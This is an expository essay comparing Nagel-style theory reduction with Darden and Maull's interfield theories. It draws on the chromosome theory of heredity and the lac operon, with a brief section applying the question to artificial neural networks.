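# Interfield theories and mechanism discovery as alternatives to theory reduction, in biology and in the study of neural networks

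## Reduction between theories, and the proposal of interfield theories

In the philosophy of science, theory reduction means explaining one theory by another from which it follows. The idea applies when two sciences study the same thing, as they often do. Physicists can describe a hot gas by its temperature and pressure or by the motions of its molecules. Biologists can study heredity by breeding flies and counting the offspring, examining cells under a microscope, or analyzing the chemistry of DNA. In such cases, must the theory of one science follow logically from the theory of the other?

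For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that theories in one area of science should be reduced to theories in a more basic one, at least as an ideal. In *Interfield Theories* (1977), Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull argued that in several important cases in biology, scientists had instead joined two areas of research with a theory about how they relate, without reducing either area to the other. Darden and others later described explanation in biology as the discovery of mechanisms, which are entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a phenomenon. The same dispute now arises over artificial neural networks. Researchers can describe what a network does and read every number inside it, but how the two descriptions connect is an open question.

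### Nagel's model of reduction

The classic statement of the older view comes from Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Reduction, for Nagel, takes place when the theory of one science, which scientists usually devised for a different subject, explains the experimental laws or the theory of another. Some reductions puzzle nobody. Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies, and since both speak of motion in much the same terms, the deduction needs no special help. The difficulty starts when the theory up for reduction contains a word that the other theory lacks. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, has the word "temperature"; the basic assumptions of mechanics do not. Logic forbids a valid argument to end in a term that appears nowhere in its premises, apart from some trivial exceptions. Nagel therefore laid down two formal conditions:

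- Connectability: added assumptions must link whatever the unfamiliar term stands for to things that the reducing theory already describes.
- Derivability: with the help of these assumptions, all the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory.

Philosophers call the linking assumptions bridge laws, and they call reduction in this sense derivational reduction. As a schema:

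reducing theory + bridge laws ⊢ reduced theory

where the sign ⊢ means "logically entails".

Nagel's worked example is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas, pV = kT. Pressure times volume equals absolute temperature times a constant, which depends on the amount of gas. The derivation begins in mechanics. Suppose that the gas consists of a great many perfectly elastic spherical molecules of equal mass, tiny compared with the distances between them, and that forces act on them only when they hit each other or the walls of the container. Suppose also, as a statistical assumption, that a molecule is as likely to be in one small region of the container with one small range of velocities as in any other, whatever the other molecules are doing. If the pressure is the average effect of the molecules' impacts on the walls, the calculation gives

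pV = 2E/3

where E is the average kinetic energy of the molecules taken together. Temperature has not come into it yet. It enters through a bridge law, 2E/3 = kT, which makes absolute temperature proportional to the energy of the molecules' motion. Put kT in place of 2E/3, and the gas law follows.

Nagel considered what sort of statement this bridge law is. It does not give the meaning of "temperature", since people who say that a glass of milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules, and many know nothing about them. It could be a convention, adopted to connect the molecular theory with measurement, or an empirical hypothesis, which might be false. Nagel thought that either reading could be right, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory. A physicist who has already tied the theory to other measurable quantities, such as viscosity or the flow of heat, can calculate the kinetic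 energy from those and then check whether temperature is proportional to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, philosophers still disagree about whether bridge laws in general state correlations or identities. A correlation is enough for the deduction, but it leaves unexplained why the two quantities always go together. An identity leaves no such fact to explain, because temperature in a gas would simply be molecular energy.

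A valid deduction is also easy to construct, since anyone can pick premises to suit the conclusion, so Nagel required independent evidence for the reducing theory. He remarked that most physicists would have thought little of deriving the Boyle–Charles law from the molecular theory if no other law had followed from the theory, because the bridge law would have had no support beyond the law it helped to derive. But the theory also connected gas laws that had seemed unrelated, and physicists used it to find versions of those laws that hold under less restrictive conditions and to search for new laws.

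Nagel's model also requires the laws and assumptions of both sciences to be stated explicitly, with fixed meanings, before anyone can check a deduction. Nagel called this an ideal and conceded that few if any sciences in active development fully meet it. According to the 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology*, critics later objected that molecular biology does not seem to consist of a small body of laws, so it is hard to say which premises the deduction would start from.

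### The unity of science as a chain of reductions

Three years before Nagel's book, Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958) based a picture of science as a whole on reduction. It sorts the things that scientists study into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things, and social groups. Anything on one level breaks down into parts that belong to the level below. Oppenheim and Putnam call the reduction of a science of wholes to a science of their parts a micro-reduction, and they point out that successive micro-reductions combine into one. They agree that it would be absurd to try to explain a psychological regularity directly from particle physics. But psychologists might one day explain it by the behavior of neurons, biochemists might explain the neurons by their chemical constitution, and physicists might explain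 the molecules by their atoms. Psychology would then have reduced to atomic physics in principle, although nobody could ever carry out the whole derivation for a single human being.

A reduction in this chain can succeed without meeting Nagel's standard. Oppenheim and Putnam took their definition of reduction from earlier work by John Kemeny and Oppenheim. On that definition, the reducing theory must explain every observation that the reduced theory explains, and it must be at least as well systematized, which means roughly that it explains at least as much relative to its complexity. It does not have to entail the reduced theory's laws, and it needs no bridge laws. The reduced theory may simply become dispensable.

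Even so, the standard needs a safeguard. Oppenheim and Putnam show why with a contrived property, "Tran", which is the property of being an atom of a transparent substance. One can then "explain" the transparency of water at the atomic level by saying that all its atoms are Tran. The logic is valid, but the explanation is empty because "Tran" is defined in terms of the transparency it is supposed to explain. To prevent this, they propose fixing in advance the vocabulary that belongs to each level, using terms that scientists already employ there. For elementary particles, these would be terms for position, mass-energy and electric charge.

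On this view, whether the chain can reach from top to bottom is an empirical question, which is why Oppenheim and Putnam call the unity of science a working hypothesis in their title. Their evidence was uneven. One of their best cases was the structure of DNA. In James Watson and Francis Crick's model, the molecule has two complementary strands, so when they separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner. This explains chemically how cells copy genetic information. But Oppenheim and Putnam judged such models far from sufficient for a complete micro-reduction of general genetic theory.

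Oppenheim and Putnam also turned to early networks of idealized neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed a net of about 10,000 elements, each either firing or not, that could carry out any predetermined sequence of logical steps. (The estimate for the human brain at the time was on the order of 10 billion neurons.) Oppenheim and Putnam thought nets of this general kind could provide hypothetical micro-reductions of memory, exact thinking and pattern recognition. The reductions were hypothetical because a net's ability to produce a behavior is no evidence that a brain produces it in the same way. They left it to neurophysiologists to find out whether brains contain anything like these nets.

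The title of the best-known reply turns theirs around: Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, defended the *dis*unity of science as a working hypothesis. Take a law of some higher-level science, "everything that is S is also T". Suppose that a thing can be S by having any one of several physical make-ups M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and that T likewise has several physical forms N₁, N₂, N₃. The bridge law for S then has to read "S if and only if M₁ or M₂ or M₃ or ...", and the law itself, translated into physical terms, becomes

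(M₁ or M₂ or M₃ or ...) → (N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or ...)

This looks like a collection of separate facts rather than a law of physics. Philosophers call the situation multiple realization, and dominance in genetics is an example. One version of a gene is dominant over another when it alone determines the trait in an organism that carries both, and quite different molecular arrangements can produce dominance.

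In defense of reduction, Elliott Sober argued that a lower-level account may be less general but deeper, because it captures differences that the higher-level law omits. Jaegwon Kim proposed local reductions, in which pain in humans reduces to one kind of neural state and pain in octopuses to another. These replies seem to me to weaken the objections to reduction without fully answering them.

 The local derivations may well go through, but the single bridge law for each term, good for every case, is gone.

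### Fields, and why they do not follow from one another

The cases from biology use four terms. A gene is the basic unit of inheritance. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Gene*, most genes code for specific proteins or segments of proteins. A chromosome contains a single long DNA molecule, with genes arranged one after another along it. Proteins are large molecules made of chains of amino acids, and they carry out many of a cell's functions. An enzyme is typically a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction.

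Darden and Maull object that Nagel writes of reducing one branch of science to another, but his conditions apply only to theories and laws, and a branch of science contains much more. They call such a branch a field. A field has a central problem, a domain of items that scientists take to be facts bearing on that problem, some general expectations about what a solution should look like, and its own techniques and methods. It often has a special vocabulary. It may also have concepts, laws and theories. At a given time, a field may have one successful theory, several competing ones, or none.

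Four fields supply their examples.

| Field | Central problem | Characteristic techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | To explain the patterns in which organisms inherit characteristics | Artificial breeding |
| Cytology | To characterize the types of cell, the structures inside them and their functions | Microscopy |
| Biochemistry | To determine the network of interactions between the molecules of a cell and their molecular surroundings | Reproducing a cell's reactions in the test tube |
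| Physical chemistry | To determine how the parts of a molecule interact under varying conditions | X-ray diffraction, mass spectrometry, electron microscopy, measurement of optical rotation |

The elements of a field change over time. Mendel's laws of inheritance, for instance, began as answers to the central problem of genetics. Once geneticists had confirmed them and knew their scope, the laws became part of the domain, the facts to be explained. Historians can often date the beginning of a field. A field begins only when somebody starts a continuing line of research with the right problem and the right technique. By this criterion, Gregor Mendel did not found a field when he bred peas and discovered a law, and genetics emerged only between 1900 and 1905.

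Darden and Maull conclude from this definition that one field cannot reduce to another in Nagel's sense, because such a reduction is a deduction, and deduction relates statements. A method of breeding flies and the goal of explaining heredity by material particles are not statements, so they cannot be deduced.

The argument is sound, but it settles less than it may seem to. A follower of Nagel can accept all of it and still ask whether the theories within those fields can be reduced, which was Nagel's concern from the start. Darden and Maull recognize this in a footnote, where they take no stand on whether a theory in one field could ever follow from a theory in another. They claim that this did not happen in the cases they examined, so their argument depends mainly on the history of those cases.

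### Interfield theories

An interfield theory is a theory that states and explains the relations between two fields. Darden and Maull do not mean by "theory" a deductive system of axioms and theorems. They kept the word because the scientists who put forward these ideas called them theories, and because the ideas solved theoretical problems. The relations that such a theory may set out include these four:

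- Location, or part and whole. One field supplies the whereabouts of something that another field has postulated. According to the chromosome theory, the genes of the geneticist are parts of the chromosomes that the cytologist sees.
- Physical nature. One field supplies what a postulated thing consists of. Geneticists had evidence for a substance that represses certain genes, and biochemists found that it was a protein.
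- Structure and function. Physical chemists determine the structure of a molecule whose function biochemists describe.
- Cause and effect. Something that one field studies brings about effects that belong to the other, as when a change in the shape of an enzyme alters its activity.

These four kinds of relation overlap. A relation between structure and function may also be causal, and a claim about location can become a more specific claim about parts, as it did when genes said to be "in or on the chromosomes" were later said to be "in" them. Darden and Maull introduce the four as examples of relations between fields, so finding a fifth would not count against their account.

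Darden and Maull also describe the circumstances in which scientists are likely to propose an interfield theory. Background knowledge already connects the two fields. Scientists in both fields want to explain different aspects of the same phenomenon, which Darden and Maull consider a stronger reason to look for a connecting theory than background knowledge alone. Questions about the phenomenon also arise in one field that its own concepts and techniques cannot answer. For example, geneticists wanted to know where genes were, but breeding experiments could not show them. By "the same phenomenon" Darden and Maull mean only that the scientists had good reasons to believe it was the same, so the condition can be applied before anyone knows whether they were right.

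Darden and Maull explain less about how scientists get from a question to an answer. On their account, scientists consider the familiar types of relation, pick the most likely one and work it out for the case at hand. Darden and Maull expressly leave aside what makes one relation more likely than another. All three of their detailed cases are also successes. The same conditions may have held before many failed attempts to join two fields, and without such failures for comparison, nobody can tell how well the conditions predict success.

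Once scientists have an interfield theory, it serves some or all of five functions:

1. It solves the problem that prompted it, by introducing a new idea about how the two fields are related.
2. It answers questions that arose in one field but that the field could not answer alone.
3. It draws attention to items in either domain that researchers had known about and neglected.
4. It predicts new items for one or both domains.
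5. It opens new lines of research, which may lead to a further interfield theory.

The relations, conditions and functions can serve as a checklist for any pair of fields, but the functions alone do not distinguish an interfield theory from a reduction. The molecular theory of gases also answered questions that researchers studying heat could not answer alone, and it led to new laws and new research. Nagel even counted such fruitfulness among the marks of a worthwhile reduction. The survival of both fields is not decisive either. Darden and Maull stress that an interfield theory eliminates no theory, field or domain, but thermodynamics also survived its reduction. Nagel noted that physicists still usually presented it as a fairly autonomous theory, whose laws one can understand and test without mentioning molecules.

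A reduction still differs from an interfield theory in requiring that someone state the laws of both sides and derive one set from the other using bridge laws. If nobody did, the case can be examined by identifying which relation the theory asserted, which of the three conditions held beforehand, and which of the five functions it went on to perform. A theory can look like a reduction without being one. Darden and Maull speculated that this is more likely when the theory asserts a causal link than when it asserts that one thing is part of another.

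Borrowing a phrase from Oppenheim and Putnam, Darden and Maull propose as a "new working hypothesis" that the unity of science is a complex network of relationships between fields, rather than the hierarchy of theories in the earlier picture. They claim no more for this hypothesis than their cases support, and they leave open whether any single analysis fits all of science. Later philosophers have remained interested in how fields connect, but they rely less on the notion of a theory and write instead about the coordination or integration of research.

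### The same question about neural networks

The reducing theory in Nagel's schema is unusually easy to write down for an artificial neural network. The network's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what it computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing one input. A behavioral theory is a set of generalizations about what the network does, stated without reference to its internals. Reducing such a theory to the weights would mean deducing its generalizations from the weights and the network's rules of calculation, using bridge laws to connect the theory's terms to numbers. A single artificial neuron in the style of McCulloch and Pitts can illustrate the whole procedure. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight of 1, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The behavioral theory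 is that the output is "true" exactly when both inputs are "true", and the bridge law is that 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The four possible pairs of inputs give the sums 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as the theory states. A large language model may have billions of weights and has far more possible inputs than anyone could check. Calculating its response to one input yields one fact about its behavior, but a reduction would have to yield the generalization. The generalizations that people care about also contain words such as "honest" or "helpful", which have no obvious counterpart among the numbers.

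## The chromosome theory: genetics and cytology

The chromosome theory of heredity, which holds that genes are parts of chromosomes, joined genetics to cytology. According to Darden and Maull, genes were still hypothetical in 1903, though their functions were known, and biologists could see chromosomes but only hypothesize about their function.

### What each field knew by 1903

Geneticists had Mendel's work on peas, which botanists rediscovered in 1900. Morgan and Bridges (1916), in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, set out the reasoning behind it. A hybrid of two plants with contrasting forms of a trait receives one factor (a version of a gene, in later language) from each parent. When the hybrid forms germ cells, the two factors separate without having altered each other, and each goes to half of the germ cells. This separation is Mendel's law of segregation. If two such hybrids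 breed together, then on average, out of every four offspring, one has two copies of the first factor, two have one of each, and one has two copies of the second. If the first factor is dominant, three of the four look alike, which gives a ratio of 3:1. Under a second law, independent assortment, the way one pair of factors separates does not affect how another pair does. Two pairs of traits then give a ratio of 9:3:3:1, the result of combining two independent 3:1 ratios.

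Cytologists used microscopes to study a different question, which was where in the germ cells the hereditary material lies. By 1900 many of them accepted that it lies in the chromosomes, the darkly staining bodies in the cell nucleus. The German biologist Theodor Boveri had observed that the number of chromosomes halves as egg cells mature and, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, had concluded that egg and sperm each contribute half a set. His work on sea urchins also gave evidence that chromosomes differ from one another. According to *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*, normal development depended more on having the right combination of chromosomes than on a particular number.

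Breeders could not locate genes, and cytologists could see chromosomes but could not tell how any one of them affected a particular trait. Boveri came closest, by studying embryos that were missing one or more whole chromosomes. The loss changed many characteristics at once, so he could not link a chromosome to a single trait such as eye color.

### The parallels

The American Walter Sutton studied the cells of the grasshopper *Brachystola magna*, whose chromosomes differ enough in size for an observer to match them up. In *On the Morphology of the Chromosome Group in Brachystola magna* (1902), he concluded that the chromosomes come in pairs, with one member from each parent, and that the members of a pair later separate. Carr (2022) reproduces the list of conclusions from Sutton's second paper, published in 1903. These conclusions parallel what breeders knew about genes in three ways.

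| | Genes, inferred from breeding | Chromosomes, seen under the microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The two factors in a hybrid do not alter each other | Each chromosome keeps its recognizable form through successive cell divisions |
| Pairs | An organism has two factors for a trait, one from each parent | The chromosomes form two matching series, one from each parent |
| Separation | Each germ cell receives one factor of the two | One of the divisions that produce germ cells sends the members of each pair to different cells |

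Sutton and Boveri independently proposed, in 1903 and 1904, that genes are in or on the chromosomes. August Weismann had suggested in 1892 that chromosomes consist of hereditary units, though his units did not obey Mendel's law. The new theory explained the parallels, since one expects a part to share at least some properties with its whole. When paired chromosomes separate into different germ cells, the genes they carry separate too.

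Three parallels are weak evidence for such a claim, because other things in a cell might also come in pairs and separate. The claim that chromosomes keep their individuality was especially open to doubt, since they spread out between divisions and become hard to follow individually. According to *Heredity and Development*, biologists who worked on breeding did not appreciate how strong Sutton's argument was in the first decade. More than ten years after the proposal, Doncaster still called it a hypothesis in *Chromosomes, Heredity and Sex*.

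### A prediction about chromosomes

If genes are in the chromosomes and assort independently, then chromosomes must assort independently too. Sutton saw that this contradicted cytologists' belief that the maternal and paternal sets of chromosomes stayed intact in the offspring and separated as units. If they did, an animal could make only two kinds of germ cell, one with all its mother's chromosomes and one with all its father's, and no two genes would ever assort independently. If each pair instead separates at random, an animal with *n* pairs can make 2ⁿ combinations. *Flavors of Non-Random Meiotic Segregation of Autosomes and Sex Chromosomes* (Pajpach, Wu and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Sutton believed the arrangement of the pairs was a matter of chance but admitted he had no definite proof. The two members of an ordinary pair look the same, so he could not tell which had gone where.

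Eleanor Carothers found grasshoppers in which one chromosome pair had a larger and a smaller member. Male grasshoppers also have an "accessory" chromosome, now called X, which has no partner and passes whole into one of the two daughter cells. Carothers used it as a marker and recorded which member of the unequal pair went with it. In 300 dividing cells, the larger member accompanied the accessory chromosome in 51.3 percent and the smaller in 48.7 percent, or about 154 cells against 146. Three hundred tosses of a fair coin would usually give a split at least that uneven. Carothers published the result in 1913 and restated it in *The Segregation and Recombination of Homologous Chromosomes as Found in Two Genera* (1917).

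A near-even total over many animals does not quite refute the older view that whole sets stay together. A male gets his accessory chromosome from his mother, so on that view her member of the unequal pair would always go with it. But her member might be the larger one in some males and the smaller one in others, and the total could still come out even. Finding both arrangements within one animal is decisive. Carothers's 1917 paper reports this in grasshoppers with three pairs in which one member was V-shaped and the other a rod. In drawings of eight cells from a single male, the V-shaped member of the smallest such pair went with the accessory chromosome in three cells and away from it in five.

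Carothers also drew 100 complete cells from two males, representing 200 daughter cells, and compared the chromosome combinations with those expected by chance. The V-shaped member of the smallest pair was expected to be with the accessory chromosome in 50 daughter cells, and was in 46. The V-shaped members of all three pairs were expected to be with the accessory chromosome in 12.5, and were in 8. Both differences are within the ordinary range of chance variation for a sample of this size.

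These counts confirmed the prediction from genetics, and other cytologists obtained similar results. The work showed that chromosomes move as the carriers of genes would have to move, although Carothers did not breed the grasshoppers or track any trait. The counts do not show that chromosomes separate at random in every species, and Pajpach and colleagues describe a growing number of exceptions, including chromosomes that get into more than half of the germ cells.

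### A prediction about genes, and an explanation for the chiasmata

Sutton and Boveri also reasoned from chromosomes to genes. An organism has few chromosomes and presumably many more genes, so some genes must share a chromosome. Those genes should tend to be inherited together, an exception to independent assortment. Geneticists call this linkage and discovered a case in 1906.

The most extensive evidence came from Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, where Morgan, Bridges and others bred the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Morgan and Bridges reported in 1916 that more than a hundred of the fly's inherited characteristics fell into four groups. Characteristics in the same group tended to be inherited together, while those in different groups were inherited independently. *Drosophila* also has four pairs of chromosomes. This agreement is impressive because researchers found the groups by counting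 offspring and the chromosomes by looking through a microscope.

But the linkage was not perfect. Suppose a female has one X chromosome with the factors for yellow body and white eyes, and another X with neither. Most of her sons are either yellow with white eyes or normal in both respects, but about one in a hundred shows only one of the two traits. Now suppose she got the factor for yellow body from one parent and the factor for white eyes from the other. Most of her sons then show only one trait, and the exceptions show both or neither. Morgan and Bridges stress that the exceptions are just as frequent in both kinds of cross. So the two factors have no special tendency to stay together. How often a son inherits both depends on whether they lie on the same X chromosome in the mother, and on how often her two X chromosomes exchange pieces at a point between the factors.

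This exchange is called crossing-over. Morgan and Bridges found that it affected the X chromosomes in about 60 percent of cases. Two exchanges at once occurred in no more than about 10 percent, and they had seen three at once only about half a dozen times. The breeding results could not be explained without an exchange, but they did not show how it happened.

Cytologists had already seen that the members of a chromosome pair intertwine at places called chiasmata while they lie side by side before separating. Nobody knew of any function for chiasmata, so cytologists had paid them little attention. Morgan suggested that they might explain crossing-over. If two intertwined chromosomes break at the same point, and each piece joins the piece now lying on its own side, each chromosome ends up with a part of the other.

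This remained a conjecture for some years. In *The Physical Basis of Heredity*, Morgan conceded that the appearance of the paired threads did not prove that an exchange had taken place. Darden and Maull write that later work showed that chromosomes do exchange parts at the chiasmata. Geneticists had thus given cytologists a reason to study a structure that cytologists had known about but neglected.

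### Bridges and the exceptional flies

The evidence so far was that genes and chromosomes behave alike in normal cases. Bridges studied what happens to the genes when the chromosomes behave abnormally.

A female *Drosophila* has two X chromosomes, and a male has an X and a Y. The gene for white eyes is on the X and is recessive, so a fly that also has the red version has red eyes. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, every normal egg has one X with the white version. Half of the sperm have the father's X, with the red version, and produce red-eyed daughters. The other half have a Y and produce white-eyed sons. The cross should produce no other kinds of fly, but Gleason's *Calvin Bridges' Experiments on Nondisjunction as Evidence for the Chromosome Theory* reports that about one fly in 1,600 was a white-eyed daughter or a red-eyed son.

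Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes occasionally fail to separate, which is called non-disjunction. The egg then gets both or neither. The possible outcomes are as follows, with O standing for a missing chromosome.

| Egg | Sperm with an X (red) | Sperm with a Y |
|---|---|---|
| One X (white), the normal case | XX, red-eyed daughter | XY, white-eyed son |
| Two X's (both white) | XXX, dies | XXY, white-eyed daughter |
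| No X | XO, red-eyed son | YO, dies |

The two exceptional kinds of fly that survive are the two that Bridges found. But a new mutation that turned a red version of the gene into a white one could also produce a white-eyed daughter. She would have ordinary XX chromosomes, whereas on Bridges's hypothesis she must be XXY. The difference is visible because the Y of *Drosophila* is hook-shaped. The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* reports that the exceptional daughters Bridges examined always had two X's and a Y. The exceptional sons had one X and no Y, and they looked like normal males but were all sterile.

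Bridges then bred the exceptional daughters to normal red-eyed males. In an XXY female, three chromosomes have to divide between two cells. Most often one X goes one way while the other X and the Y go the other way. Eggs of both kinds contain a single X, so the daughters have red eyes and the sons white eyes, as usual. In a minority of divisions, both X's go one way and the Y the other:

- An egg with two X's and a sperm with a Y give another white-eyed XXY daughter.
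- An egg with only a Y and a sperm with an X give a red-eyed son. He is XY, like any normal male, but his X comes from his father.
- The two remaining combinations, XXX and YY, die.

Exceptional flies should therefore be much more common in this generation, and they were. Gleason reports that 5 percent of daughters and 5 percent of sons were exceptional in the 1913 experiments, and Morgan and Bridges put the rate at about 4 percent in 1916. That is more than sixty times the original rate. The hypothesis also implies that about half of the normal-looking red-eyed daughters should have an extra Y, because about half of the single-X eggs contain one. The extra Y cannot be detected from the flies' eyes, but Morgan and Bridges report that microscopic examination found XXY females in the expected classes and proportions.

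This is much stronger evidence than the parallels. Rare exceptions to the usual inheritance of eye color occurred together with rare exceptions to the usual distribution of the X, and one could predict the flies' chromosomes from their eye color. Bridges bred flies with many other X-linked genes and found the same pattern. The experiment covers only genes on the X. The case for the other chromosomes rested on the match between four linkage groups and four chromosome pairs, and on the lack of any reason to think the X was special in this respect.

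### How well the theory fits Darden and Maull's account

In the 1910s and 1920s, Morgan's group turned the theory's claim about where genes are located into the claim that genes are parts of chromosomes. All three of Darden and Maull's conditions held before the theory was proposed: cytologists already suspected that chromosomes contained the hereditary material, both fields were trying to explain heredity, and each had a question it could not answer. The theory also performed all five functions that Darden and Maull assign to interfield theories. Bridges's work best illustrates the last, opening new research, because neither breeding nor microscopy alone could have tested the non-disjunction hypothesis so thoroughly.

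But Darden and Maull's conditions leave out the main prompt for the theory, the similarities between genes and chromosomes. They themselves write that these similarities mattered more historically than the unanswered questions did. Two fields can study the same phenomenon and have unanswered questions without having found such similarities. The list would be more informative if it included the independent discovery of matching properties, at least for theories about parts and wholes.

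### Could a follower of Nagel call this a reduction?

Darden and Maull thought it unlikely that anyone would claim that the chromosome theory reduced cytology to genetics, or the reverse. Both fields certainly survived. Still, a defender of Nagel's model can construct a respectable derivation. It starts from three statements about chromosomes that cytologists could support by 1917:

1. Chromosomes come in pairs, with one member from each parent.
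2. When germ cells form, the members of each pair go to different cells.
3. The way one pair separates makes no difference to how another pair does.

The bridge law must be stronger than "genes are parts of chromosomes", because if both versions of a gene could be in the same chromosome, they would not have to separate. It should state that the two versions lie at corresponding places on the two members of a chromosome pair. Segregation then follows from the first two statements, and independent assortment follows from the third, but only for genes on different pairs. The derivation therefore corrects Mendel's second law, much as the molecular theory of gases led physicists to more widely applicable versions of the gas laws. It also resembles how geneticists reasoned at the time. Morgan and Bridges argued that if chromosomes carry the genes, there should be as many linkage groups as pairs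 of chromosomes.

One might object that the same bridge law also allows a deduction in the opposite direction. Sutton started from the independent assortment of genes and concluded that chromosomes must separate independently. Nagel's two formal conditions do not determine which deduction is the reduction. A Nagelian can reply that only one of them is explanatory, because chromosomes carry genes and so their movements produce the ratios a breeder observes among flies, not the reverse. That seems right, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher later also held that cytology explains independent assortment.

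The derivation also doesn't reach the traits that breeders count, such as red and white eyes. It only shows how genes reach the germ cells. To get a ratio of 3 to 1, one must add that a certain gene affects eye color and that one version of it is dominant, and both premises came from breeding. Cytology had no terms for "dominant" or "white-eyed", and the statement that a gene is part of a chromosome does not supply any. In Nagel's gas example, by contrast, the bridge law linking temperature to molecular energy left no term in the gas law unconnected.

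The positions of the genes raise a similar difficulty. Deriving how often yellow body and white eyes are inherited separately requires knowing where the two genes lie on the X chromosome and how often exchanges occur between those places. Morgan and Bridges had worked out their map of the X from the frequency of crossing-over in their crosses, so deriving those frequencies from the map would only reproduce the data used to make it. Microscopists could see the X, but they could not identify the part of it that was the gene for white eyes.

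A defender of Nagel can thus claim that segregation and a corrected law of independent assortment can be derived from cytology, which is more than Darden and Maull's remark allows. The derivation does not cover how genes affect traits, which geneticists also wanted to explain.

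## The operon and allosteric regulation: genetics, biochemistry and physical chemistry

Cytology had left open how a gene affects a trait. By the late 1950s biologists knew that genes consist of DNA and that many genes determine enzymes, so they could study part of this question in bacteria. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wanted to know why a cell makes a certain enzyme at some times and not at others. Their answer, the operon theory of 1961, connected genetics with biochemistry. In 1965 Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux published a theory that connected biochemistry with physical chemistry. This theory includes an equation, so one can check exactly which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

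### The puzzle of enzyme induction

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, because it can make β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose into two simpler sugars. *The lac repressor* (Lewis, 2005) reports that a cell without lactose has a few molecules of the enzyme, while one living on lactose has several thousand. Biologists call this rise enzyme induction, and a substance that causes it an inducer.

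Monod came across enzyme induction in 1940 while feeding bacteria two sugars at once. With some pairs of sugars, the culture grew, stopped growing, and then grew again. A common explanation of induction at the time was that the sugar converts an existing protein into the enzyme that breaks the sugar down. Monod's Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), describes two pieces of evidence against this. Experiments with isotopic labels showed that the bacteria build the enzyme anew from amino acids. His group also tested many galactosides, the chemical family to which lactose belongs. Some induced the enzyme strongly although the enzyme could not break them down, while phenyl-galactoside, which the enzyme breaks down very well, did not induce it at all. The inducer therefore had to act on some part of the cell other than the enzyme.

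Mutants gave a clue to what that part was. "Constitutive" mutants make three proteins whether or not an inducer is present: β-galactosidase; a permease, which brings lactose into the cell; and a transacetylase, whose function was then unknown. Each protein has its own gene (*z* for β-galactosidase), but a single mutation in another gene, *i*, changed the production of all three.

One explanation was that the mutant version, *i*⁻, produces an internal inducer that does the job of lactose. The other was that the normal version, *i*⁺, produces a substance that blocks synthesis of the enzymes, and the mutant fails to make this substance. Testing these explanations requires a cell with both versions. If *i*⁻ makes an inducer, *i*⁻ should be dominant and the cell should make the enzymes all the time. If *i*⁺ makes a blocking substance, *i*⁺ should be dominant and the cell should need lactose to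 make the enzymes.

### The mating experiment

A bacterium normally has only one copy of each gene, but when *E. coli* mate, a male cell injects DNA into a female without mixing the cells' other contents. In 1959 Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod used this to put both versions of *i* into one cell. According to Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment*, the males were sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and to a virus called T6, and the females were resistant to both, so the experimenters could measure the enzyme in the females alone.

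They made the cross in both directions, with no inducer present.

| Male's genes | Female's genes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *i*⁺ *z*⁺ | *i*⁻ *z*⁻ | Enzyme production starts at once at the maximum rate, and later shuts down |
| *i*⁻ *z*⁻ | *i*⁺ *z*⁺ | No enzyme production |

Both crosses give cells with the same genes, so the difference can be explained only by the rest of the cell. A female with *i*⁻ contains no blocking substance, so the *z*⁺ gene starts working as soon as it arrives. The *i*⁺ gene that arrives with it takes time to produce enough of the substance to stop *z*⁺. A female with *i*⁺ already contains the substance. Adding an inducer prevented the shutdown in the first cross.

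This ruled out the internal inducer, because if there were one, the *i*⁻ version should have kept production going. Jacob and Monod called the product of *i*⁺ the repressor and concluded that an inducer works by inhibiting an inhibitor. Monod had considered this "theory of double bluff" earlier but had not taken it very seriously. He was won over when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed the same idea at a seminar in Paris, as the first results of the crosses were coming in.

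### The operon theory

A repressor must have a target, which Jacob and Monod called the operator. Jacob (1965), in *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, compared the system to a house with two doors, each with its own radio receiver, and two transmitters that send the same signal to keep the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut. If one receiver breaks, its door opens and the other stays shut. Mutations in the operator should therefore affect only the genes on the same piece of DNA.

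Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L'opéron*, tested this with bacteria that carried an extra copy of the lactose genes. They started with cells that had two working copies of *i*, so a mutation disabling one copy would have no visible effect, and looked for mutants that made enzyme without an inducer. To see which copy of *z* was active, they used versions of the gene whose protein does not work as an enzyme but can be measured with antibodies. As predicted, without an inducer, the *z* gene next to the mutated operator made its protein and the other *z* gene did not.

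The full theory appeared in 1961. An operon is a group of neighboring genes that share one operator. When there is no lactose, the lactose operon works as follows:

1. The cell makes the repressor from the *i* gene.
2. The repressor binds to the operator.
3. While it is there, the cell cannot copy the operon's genes into messenger RNA, the short-lived copy from which cells make proteins. Almost none of the three proteins appear.

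When lactose is the main food available:

1. Some lactose enters the cell, and the few molecules of β-galactosidase already there turn a little of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
2. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which then no longer holds on to the operator.
3. The cell copies the genes into messenger RNA and makes the enzyme, the permease and the transacetylase.
4. When the lactose runs out, the repressor binds to the operator again.

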